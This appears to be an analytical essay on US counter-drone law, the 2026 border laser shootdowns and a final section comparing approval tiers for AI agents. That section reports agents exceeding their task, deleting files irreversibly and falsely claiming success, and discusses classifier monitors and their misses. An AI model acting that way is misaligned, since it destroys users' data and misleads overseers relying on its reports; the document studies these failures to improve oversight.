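Radio rules may also delay jammer updates. If an update uses frequencies or power levels outside those a police department has already coordinated, the department must coordinate again before deploying the update. A department with a jammer like Pulsar might receive a new countermeasure within hours and then wait for permission to use it.

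### Hegseth's memos on delay

The military also has to wait for approval to jam. The commission considers military jammers exempt from section 333, but Pentagon offices still have to request frequencies from authorities in several departments. Vincent reports that Hegseth, in a memo of 28 September 2026, gave the Pentagon's chief information officer 30 days to review how offices make these requests and recommend ways to speed up approval. The memo also requires officials to treat delays in counter-drone requests as operational risks.

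Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. That phrase describes the old rule about base boundaries better than radio clearance, because other departments protect air traffic control, satellite navigation and emergency radio. A defence secretary can send those departments better requests, but they must approve the frequencies.

The memo also addresses hard-kill weapons. It makes the task force the central repository for hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that each weapon's safety review can build on earlier work. It calls for a single software approval process to cut the wait for tested systems from months to days or weeks. The memo therefore does not establish that approval takes longer for jammers than for guns. At a particular base, however, an interceptor with a completed safety review could be ready while a jammer still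 lacked a frequency. The interceptor also needs a radio link, but that link only requires a clear channel, whereas a jammer is meant to make a channel unusable.

The corrected copy of 5 November mainly changed who handles the legal work. Vincent reports that it removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to coordinate legal help and fielding reviews. Pentagon offices now send completed legal reviews to the department's top lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. The task force, which is responsible for removing delays, is therefore also an intermediary between the reviewers and the general counsel.

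Under the "risk of inaction" rule described earlier, a Pentagon frequency manager who refused a request to jam satellite navigation next to a busy airport would apparently have to report the refusal, even if the jamming would have endangered aircraft. The loss of navigation on Flight 8243 illustrates that danger.

### Germany and France

Germany's Aviation Security Act long let the military force an aircraft away, make it land, threaten force or fire warning shots, but not shoot it down. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down an earlier provision for shooting down hijacked airliners, ruling that the state could not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground. That objection does not apply to a drone with nobody on board. In November 2025, the German cabinet approved a bill to let soldiers use armed force against drones when helping the police to prevent an especially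 serious accident.

France has had a specific law on jamming since 2021. Article L213-2 of its Internal Security Code allows certain state services to disable a drone's radio equipment if a threat is imminent or to keep the drone out of a forbidden zone. The article does not authorize shooting drones down.

Both countries come closer than the United States to the battlefield distinction between soft kill and hard kill, because their legislators considered one kind of effect at a time. An American agency receives authority for all the listed effects at once and has to find the limits in regulations, equipment lists and local orders. This makes it easier to change weapons when jamming fails, but leaves more of the decision about force to unelected officials.

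### Objections about air safety

The federal statutes require agencies to coordinate with the FAA, but they don't clearly give it a veto. If the Secretary of Transportation warns that the military's methods would harm civil aviation, section 130i requires the Secretary of Defense to consult him about reducing the harm, but not to stop using those methods. The FAA can still close airspace, but only if it knows about the danger in time. A later section covers the 2026 laser incidents near the Mexican border and the agreement agencies signed that November.

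Notice given after jamming starts may also come too late. Police have five minutes to report a jammer, and an airliner descending at 250 knots covers about 24 miles in that time. Its crew could lose satellite navigation and be close to landing before a controller learned why.

Defenders of the present system reply that a veto over each engagement would be useless, because the drone would arrive before a decision could be made. The Code of Federal Regulations offers a reasonable compromise for police by letting the FAA approve a combination of technology, place and airspace in advance. When other aircraft are likely to be near, the police must also assign someone to track them and stay in direct contact with the operator. Section 130i contains no such requirement for the military, so similar protection at a base depends on the base's own procedures.

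Mumm also argues that a drone falling on a city is unlikely to hit anyone, because people occupy little of the ground and buildings shelter many of them. This is reasonable for a single drone over ordinary streets, but not over a full stadium, which is one of the places police most want to protect.

### Objections about privacy and protest

To find a suspicious drone, a system may have to read the control signals of every drone nearby, including drones flown by journalists and hobbyists. The exemptions let agencies do this without the court orders that wiretap law would normally require. Agencies may keep the records for up to 180 days, or longer for an investigation, a lawsuit or a continuing security operation.

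The police rule requires officers to use the narrowest interception settings that work, delete irrelevant material and avoid using the system only to gather evidence for a prosecution. They may not count constitutionally protected activity, such as filming a protest, as part of a threat.

These safeguards are weaker when the airspace is closed. A journalist who flies a drone in a no-fly zone to film a march has broken a flight restriction, and officers may treat that violation as a sign of a threat even though they must ignore the filming. The rule bars agencies from using their powers "solely" to interfere with protected activity, so an agency with a second reason could still jam the drone. A camera does not prove a drone is harmless, since an attacker's drone could easily carry one. Officials therefore have reason to check the drone more closely, but not to treat every flight in the zone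 as dangerous.

Congress requires the Pentagon to publish an annual report on how many drones it detected and acted against, whether it seized or destroyed any improperly, and whether any were engaged in protected activity, where this is reasonably clear. These reports could show how many drones the military should have left alone, which General Guillot's figure for defeated drones does not.

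## The 2026 border lasers: shots at the wrong targets

In February 2026, the airport in El Paso, a Texas city of nearly 700,000 on the Mexican border, closed because the FAA and other federal agencies coordinated poorly over a military laser. Government crews in the area fired at what was probably a party balloon, and about two weeks later they shot down another agency's drone.

C4ISRNet (2026) identifies the weapon in both cases as the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser, a 20-kilowatt vehicle-mounted laser. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, calls the underlying system LOCUST. The laser is attractive for domestic use because it fires no shells that could fall on a town and, according to the company's chief executive, usually costs about $3 a shot.

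### The balloon near El Paso

In January, the Pentagon lent the laser to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), according to Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. In early February, CBP personnel fired it near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside the El Paso airport, at an object they believed was a drug cartel's drone.

Late on 10 February, the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace within ten miles of the airport, up to 18,000 feet, but lifted it about eight hours later. By then airlines had cancelled 14 flights, and medical evacuation flights had diverted to Las Cruces, 45 miles away.

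Accounts differ on whether the laser hit anything. *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser*, by Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, cites a source who said the laser shot down four balloons made of mylar, a shiny plastic film. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) mentions only one balloon. But Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the firing "did not hit a target". These accounts are compatible if the Associated Press meant that the laser hit no drone. The laser probably destroyed at least one balloon, since several news organisations reported it, but they may have relied on some of the same anonymous sources.

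Accounts also differ on who fired. An official told Fox News that the military shot the balloon, but according to most other accounts, CBP was operating the laser. Defense Department personnel were present, which may explain the confusion.

The Trump administration attributed the airspace closure to an incursion by cartel drones. That explanation is weak. More than 1,000 drones a month cross this border, and the FAA doesn't normally close airports because of them. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's risks on 20 February, and the ten-day closure would have ended on 21 February. The timing suggests the FAA wanted to keep aircraft away until that meeting. It may have been reacting to the balloon shot, to plans for more firing, or to both.

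### The government drone near Fort Hancock

About two weeks later, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles from El Paso. *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) dates the shot to 26 February, but Bloomberg's *Pentagon Laser Downs Customs Border Patrol Drone in Texas* (2026) reports that the FAA learned on 25 February that it had happened. The earlier date is probably right. The agencies first acknowledged the shot publicly on the 26th, which would explain Ding's later date.

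CBP launched the drone without telling the laser unit, an official told Bloomberg. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP described the target as "seemingly threatening" and said it was flying in military airspace. They did not explain why it seemed threatening.

Congressional aides estimated that the drone cost $30 million, according to DroneXL (2026). No agency has confirmed the model. If the estimate is right, the drone was probably much larger than the modified hobby drones that cartels mostly fly, and a clear camera picture should have raised doubts that it was a cartel drone.

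On the day the agencies acknowledged the Fort Hancock shot, senators asked Mark Ditlevson, the nominee to run the Pentagon's homeland defence policy, about the laser firing near El Paso. He argued that the law required the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA, not to get its approval. Senator Jack Reed replied, "The coordination failed." Ditlevson may well have been right about the law, but two people told Bloomberg that the required coordination had not been happening.

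### Where the beam goes after the drone

A laser beam that misses a drone keeps going in a straight line, whereas a shell falls to the ground, usually within a few kilometres. If a crew aims ten degrees above the horizon at a drone two kilometres away, the beam is about 350 metres above the ground when it reaches the drone. At 30 kilometres, it is more than 5,000 metres (about 17,000 feet) up, where airliners may be climbing or descending.

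The weapon focuses its light on the drone, so the beam spreads out and weakens beyond it. If a 20-kilowatt laser with a 30-centimetre mirror (an invented size) focused on that drone, the beam would be about 2.7 metres wide at 20 kilometres. Ignoring losses in the air, it would deliver about 3.5 kilowatts per square metre there, roughly 3.5 times the strength of direct sunlight.

An airliner's metal skin would easily withstand that, but a pilot's eyes might not, because the eye focuses laser light onto a tiny spot on the retina. The Week's *El Paso airspace closure tied to FAA-Pentagon standoff* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that such lasers can temporarily blind or distract pilots. The danger is greatest during take-off and landing, when a pilot has little time or height to recover.

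Crews can reduce the danger by firing only when the sky behind the target is clear. A gunner also has to consider where a missed shot will land, but a laser crew has to check a much longer line of fire, including for aircraft too far away to see.

### What the March tests covered

On 7 and 8 March, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 and the FAA tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) gives the fullest account, based mainly on interviews with the task force's deputy director, Colonel Scott McLellan.

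Testers fired the laser at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 on the ground. A task force spokesperson said that up to eight seconds of exposure at the laser's maximum effective range caused no structural damage. Eight seconds is a demanding test, since an airliner flying at 250 knots would cross a stationary beam in about half a second. The range is less reassuring, because an aircraft taking off near the weapon could be much closer and meet a more concentrated beam. McLellan said testers fired from various distances, but the published result covers only the longest.

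The tests also used a bare fuselage with no pilots inside. Army Technology reports that the tests "informed analysis of aircrew eye safety", but the task force did not release the results.

The testers also checked an automatic shut-off. Airliners broadcast their positions, and the laser is designed not to fire when it detects a broadcast close to its line of aim. On the second day, testers flew several aircraft behind simulated targets to trigger the shut-off. An unplanned shutdown was perhaps a more convincing test. It happened while the laser was tracking a target without firing, because a distant aircraft approaching Albuquerque had come within about one degree of its aim. One degree is about 1.7 kilometres at a distance of 100 kilometres, so the shut-off seems to leave a generous margin.

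However, a shut-off that relies on broadcasts may not protect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting or is broadcasting a false position. As the flight to Grozny showed, interference with satellite navigation can cause either problem. A base that jams satellite navigation while using a laser could therefore disable one of the laser's safeguards. McLellan said that the tests included "unknown aircraft", but did not say whether the laser could detect one that wasn't broadcasting.

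On 10 April, the FAA (2026) announced that the system did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft" with proper safety controls in place. The assessment covered a high-energy laser, so it does not show that microwave weapons such as Leonidas are safe near airliners. The accompanying agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). Pre-approval should reduce the need for emergency closures like the one at El Paso.

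Neither the tests nor the shut-off addressed the mistakes made in February. AeroVironment's Aaron Westman said that when an operator presses the fire button, LOCUST checks, for example, whether the laser is pointing away from protected zones, whether it has locked on to a target and whether its safety switches are engaged. None of these examples checks what the target is, so a party balloon or a government drone outside the protected zones could pass all of them.

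### Eleven drones in ten days

The military put the laser into regular use in August, this time in the Rio Grande Valley in southern Texas. *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026) reports that the military shot down three drones on 25 and 26 August. The military called them "a physical threat" to military and CBP personnel, but did not disclose where it shot them down or on which side of the border. By early September, it had shot down 11 drones in total.

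The military has published little about how crews decided to fire:

| Shot | Who approved it | Why the crew considered it a threat | Was soft kill tried first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Fort Bliss, early February | Hegseth approved the loan; nobody has named who approved the shot | Believed to be a cartel drone | Not public |
| Near Fort Hancock, late February | Someone in the military, not named | "Seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace | Not public |
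| Rio Grande Valley, August and September | Someone in the military, not named | Described as a threat to personnel, at least for the first three | Not public |

An official told NPR that the Pentagon had "permitted" CBP to shoot down the suspected drone near Fort Bliss, according to Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). That could mean the Pentagon approved that particular shot, or only that it had lent CBP the laser.

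Soft kill was available in the Rio Grande Valley. Watson (2026) reported for CBS News that the military already used jamming to send some drones back where they came from. Officials told her that the military had stopped about 300 cartel-linked drones since January, including the 11 shot down by the laser, so other methods stopped most of them.

In many layered defences, the crew uses hard kill because jamming has failed. But Colonel Robert Felicio, who commands a brigade on the border, told Watson that a jammed drone can come back, whereas destroying it ensures that "that tool can't be used again against you". By that reasoning, a crew might choose the laser even when jamming would work. This makes identification more important, because a friendly drone may survive being jammed by mistake.

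### Did the laser cause the 75% fall?

*Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026) reports that military officials told Watson the number of drones probing the border in the Rio Grande Valley had fallen by roughly 75% within two weeks of the laser's first shots. The officials acknowledged that other causes, such as pilots changing routes, might have contributed.

The laser could plausibly have had a large effect. Suppose flights fell from 40 a day to 10 (invented numbers), or about three fewer flights a day for each of the 11 drones destroyed. If those drones had each been making several short trips a day, losing them could explain much of the fall. If each had flown only once a day, most of the fall would have to come from pilots who stopped flying, moved elsewhere or found ways to avoid detection.

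A comparison with a part of the border that had no laser would help to separate these explanations. The Rio Grande Valley figures are the same in each of these invented cases:

| Flights a day in the valley | Flights a day elsewhere | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40, then 10 | 20, then 50 | Pilots moved their flights |
| 40, then 10 | 20, then 5 | Something reduced flights along the whole border |
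| 40, then 10 | 20, then 20 | Something local, possibly the laser |

Even the last pattern would not prove that the laser was responsible, because bad weather or a police operation in the valley could produce it too. The military would also need to show how much the number of flights normally varies. If it sent the laser to the valley because activity there was unusually high, flights would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Smugglers might also stop flying for two weeks while they worked out what had destroyed their drones, then start again.

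The September figures show that the laser can bring down drones outside a test range, but not how often crews picked the right target. Officials described all 300 drones as linked to cartels without publishing evidence, and in February the administration blamed cartel drones for an airspace closure that probably had more to do with its own laser. A useful report would include how often crews aimed at something and then decided not to fire, and what the object turned out to be.

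### Why human approval did not prevent the February shots

Nothing public suggests that the February shots were automated. AeroVironment says an operator presses the fire button on LOCUST, so people probably approved both shots. Software may have labelled the targets, and operators tend to trust such labels, but no agency has released what the screens showed.

At Fort Bliss, the operators needed better evidence of what the object was. A balloon drifts with the wind, has no rotors and sends no radio signals. Radio silence would not have ruled out a drone, because a drone flying a stored route may also send no signals. But movement that matched the wind should have raised doubts, and so should a good camera image, though a small shiny object may be hard to recognise from far away.

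At Fort Hancock, better sensors might have helped, but a phone call from CBP would probably have been enough. The FAA had restricted flights in the area before the shot. Such a restriction keeps most harmless aircraft away, so a crew can reasonably be more suspicious of any that remain. That reasoning fails when another agency flies there without telling the crew. The restriction may even have made the crew more confident in its mistake.

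Trying soft kill first would have been an unreliable safeguard. Jamming has no effect on a balloon, so the crew might have concluded it was facing a drone built to resist jamming. Jamming the CBP drone might have alerted its pilots, who could then have called the military, but it might also have crashed the drone.

Requiring a more senior officer to approve each shot would not have helped much either, if that officer saw the same screen and knew nothing about CBP's flights. Giving the laser crew a live display of every government drone in the area, and having the software block shots at them, would be more useful. CBP could send its drones' positions over an encrypted link to keep smugglers from using them to avoid the drones. Someone would still have to make sure every drone was on the display before it took off.

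According to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), agency leaders admitted in a classified briefing on 4 March that "serious interagency failures and missteps" had affected the February incidents. Nine days later, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate how officials decided to use the laser (Shepardson, 2026, *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents*). Such an investigation could establish who approved each shot and what they knew at the time.

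### The November agreement

On 9 November, the Departments of Transportation, War, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on evaluating counter-drone systems. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) summarises its terms. The departments will work with the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission when developing systems to detect, stop or take over drones. The FAA will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks a system needs further precautions. This should prevent a repeat of the sequence at El Paso, where CBP used the laser before the FAA had finished considering its risks.

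The announced terms do less about identification. They don't require anyone to tell laser crews about friendly drones, and they don't settle who has the final say when several agencies operate in the same airspace, a gap C4ISRNet had pointed out in the April agreement. The FAA's power to restrict airspace would not have saved the CBP drone, which was apparently already in a restricted area when the soldiers shot it down.

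## Approval tiers for AI agents: how far the comparison holds

Like the crews of the border lasers, many office workers and programmers who use AI agents now face an approval step, often dozens of times a day. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can run commands, send messages or spend money. Developers usually let agents take minor steps freely but require approval for serious ones, much as many drone defences allow jamming freely but require approval to fire guns. None of the sources used here makes this comparison.

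### What agents may do without asking

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes Claude Code, an agent for programmers. In its default mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those in the project folder without asking, according to Anthropic's documentation. A second AI model reviews most other actions before they run and by default blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

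Several parties assign the tier. Anthropic writes the default list, the classifier applies it to each action, and users and administrators add rules. A user can also lift many of the blocks by naming the action and its exact target. The tiers also change over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the blocked actions, but the current documentation lists it as allowed.

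OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for agents that work in a user's email, files and other apps: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and allow everything. An action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Examples include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase. The document doesn't list the actions that count as low-risk, so a user who chooses that setting leaves the judgement to OpenAI's software.

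The French developer Mistral uses a simpler rule. According to its *Safety and approvals*, Mistral's agent asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. This rule is easier to understand than a risk score, but it puts creating a calendar entry in the same tier as deleting a database.

### Do frequent prompts make approval a habit?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment is better evidence. Partway through each session, one of the prompts contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared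 with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Even early in a session, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

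People did better in a smaller experiment with plainer prompts (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven, and 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

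Another group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants still approved 67% of the agent's requests to act beyond the task. This suggests that the number of prompts is not the whole problem. The comparison is imperfect, because these participants saw prompts only where their own rules said "ask", and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended. They also chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they settled few decisions in advance.

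Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't reliably take the same care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

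*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving instead of growing trust. But people who stop approving each step haven't necessarily stopped supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In drone-defence terms, they had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring and intervening when needed (on the loop).

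### An agent cleans up a company's files

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent reads the files, moves 600 old ones to an archive, deletes 200 that it takes to be duplicates and then deletes the backups. The Claude Code column is inferred from the published rules.

| Agent's step | Likely treatment in Claude Code | Drone defence | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
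| Read files | Automatic, though the first read outside the project folder may need approval | Detect | Well: neither changes the target, but both can expose private information |
| Move files to an archive | Probably automatic inside the project folder | Jam | Fairly well: often reversible, but can disrupt other people |
| Delete files | Blocked if irreversible, unless the user named the files | Take over | Poorly: deletion is harsher than moving, but takeover is often milder than jamming |
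| Delete backups | Probably blocked, though the list doesn't name backups | Shoot | Well: there may be no way back |

Agents make mistakes with the milder steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. In some, the agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive or rename. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved data that nobody could fully recover. The share among all such mistakes is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they quickly fixed.

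### Undoing a step, and steps that add up

A company can make many of an agent's actions reversible before the agent starts. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, so even a deletion takes effect only after review. A drone defence can choose a gentler effector, but it can't try out a shot and then cancel the result.

This doesn't work for everything an agent does. Nobody can cancel a payment order that the bank has carried out, or take back a password that a stranger has seen. Anthropic estimated that about 8,000 of 998,481 sampled agent actions (0.8%) were irreversible. But its software classified each action separately, so the estimate would miss harm caused by a combination of actions.

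In the cleanup, deleting a file is recoverable while its backup exists, and deleting the backup does no immediate harm while the file exists. A reviewer who considered each deletion alone could put both in a mild tier, but together they destroy the data. Claude Code's classifier receives part of the session's history, so it might detect the problem if one agent did both. It would be less likely to do so if a different agent had deleted the files the week before. A better rule would set the tier by how many good copies would remain, and require approval to delete the last one.

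The three-ring base described earlier had the same weakness, because its jammer could push a harmless drone towards its gun. In both cases, someone has to review the rules together, since each rule can look reasonable by itself.

### An agent can usually wait

The most important difference between an agent and an air defence is how long each can wait for approval. If nobody answers the file-cleaning agent's request, the files stay where they are and the company pays for another night of storage, but a drone keeps approaching while an air-defence operator waits for permission to fire.

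An agent can therefore treat silence as a refusal. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, an action doesn't run if its automatic review times out, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the three-ring example, by contrast, the gun fired if the operator never replied. The best argument for pre-authorizing a gun is that there may be no time to ask, but that is almost no reason to let an agent delete backups without asking. However, an agent shutting out a computer intruder may have only seconds, and one buying a ticket may lose it by waiting.

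Because the agent can wait, the person can open a few of the files, ask a colleague who owns them, or leave the decision until morning.

Large numbers of requests are still a problem with AI agents, but they mostly use up the reviewer's attention rather than the time available, as they do in a drone raid. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 went beyond the area where Codex may work freely. At five seconds each, the figure used earlier for drone approvals, a person would need an hour to approve all 720. Nothing would be lost while they worked through the queue, but they would probably read the last request less carefully than the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource for this reason, although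 its results come from modelling and not from tests on people.

Companies can reduce the number of approval requests people receive by letting software answer most of them. In OpenAI's sample, a separate AI reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A user who gets three questions can think about each one, but won't see any mistakes among the 713 approvals. In tests, the reviewer caught about 90% of artificial examples of agents doing more than the user wanted.

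Agents can also ask for approval of larger decisions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. For the cleanup, the agent could send one list of the 200 files it wants to delete. This resembles approving an attack on a group of drones, although the files, unlike drones, will stay in place while someone checks the list.

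### When the severity label is wrong

In a test by Anthropic, an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than employees wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

This mistake differs from Patriot's in 2003, when the software misidentified the aircraft and a better sensor might have corrected it. An agent may know exactly what a file is and still not know whether the company wants to keep it. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. The agent could have settled this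 by asking the user, whereas an air-defence crew usually can't ask the drone's pilot.

Labels can also be wrong before an agent acts. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort tools into categories such as deleting or spending, using only their descriptions. When a simulated user banned a category, the system failed to block 14% of the tools in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Codex relies partly on labels from tool developers. It always asks before using a connected tool labelled "destructive", but a careless developer might leave the label off. The label "soft kill" causes a similar problem for drone defences.

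### Checking a mild step before a stronger one

The result of moving files is much easier to check than the result of jamming a drone. After moving 600 files, the agent can count them, compare them with the originals in the backup and try opening a few. A radar crew has to guess from a drone's movements whether jamming worked.

However, the company shouldn't rely on the agent's report that the move succeeded. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted to harm it had caused, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. But when the experimental file system showed agents what their commands had changed, they noticed and undid hidden damage in eight of 11 test tasks.

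A false report of success also has opposite effects in the two settings. In a drone defence, a false report that jamming worked keeps the crew from firing the gun. The file-cleaning agent deletes the backups once archiving succeeds, so a false report leads it to take the stronger step. If the check missed damage to six of the 600 archived files, deleting the backups would destroy the last good copies of those files. A drone crew unsure whether jamming worked may have to fire anyway, but the company can keep its backups for another month if it is unsure about the archive.
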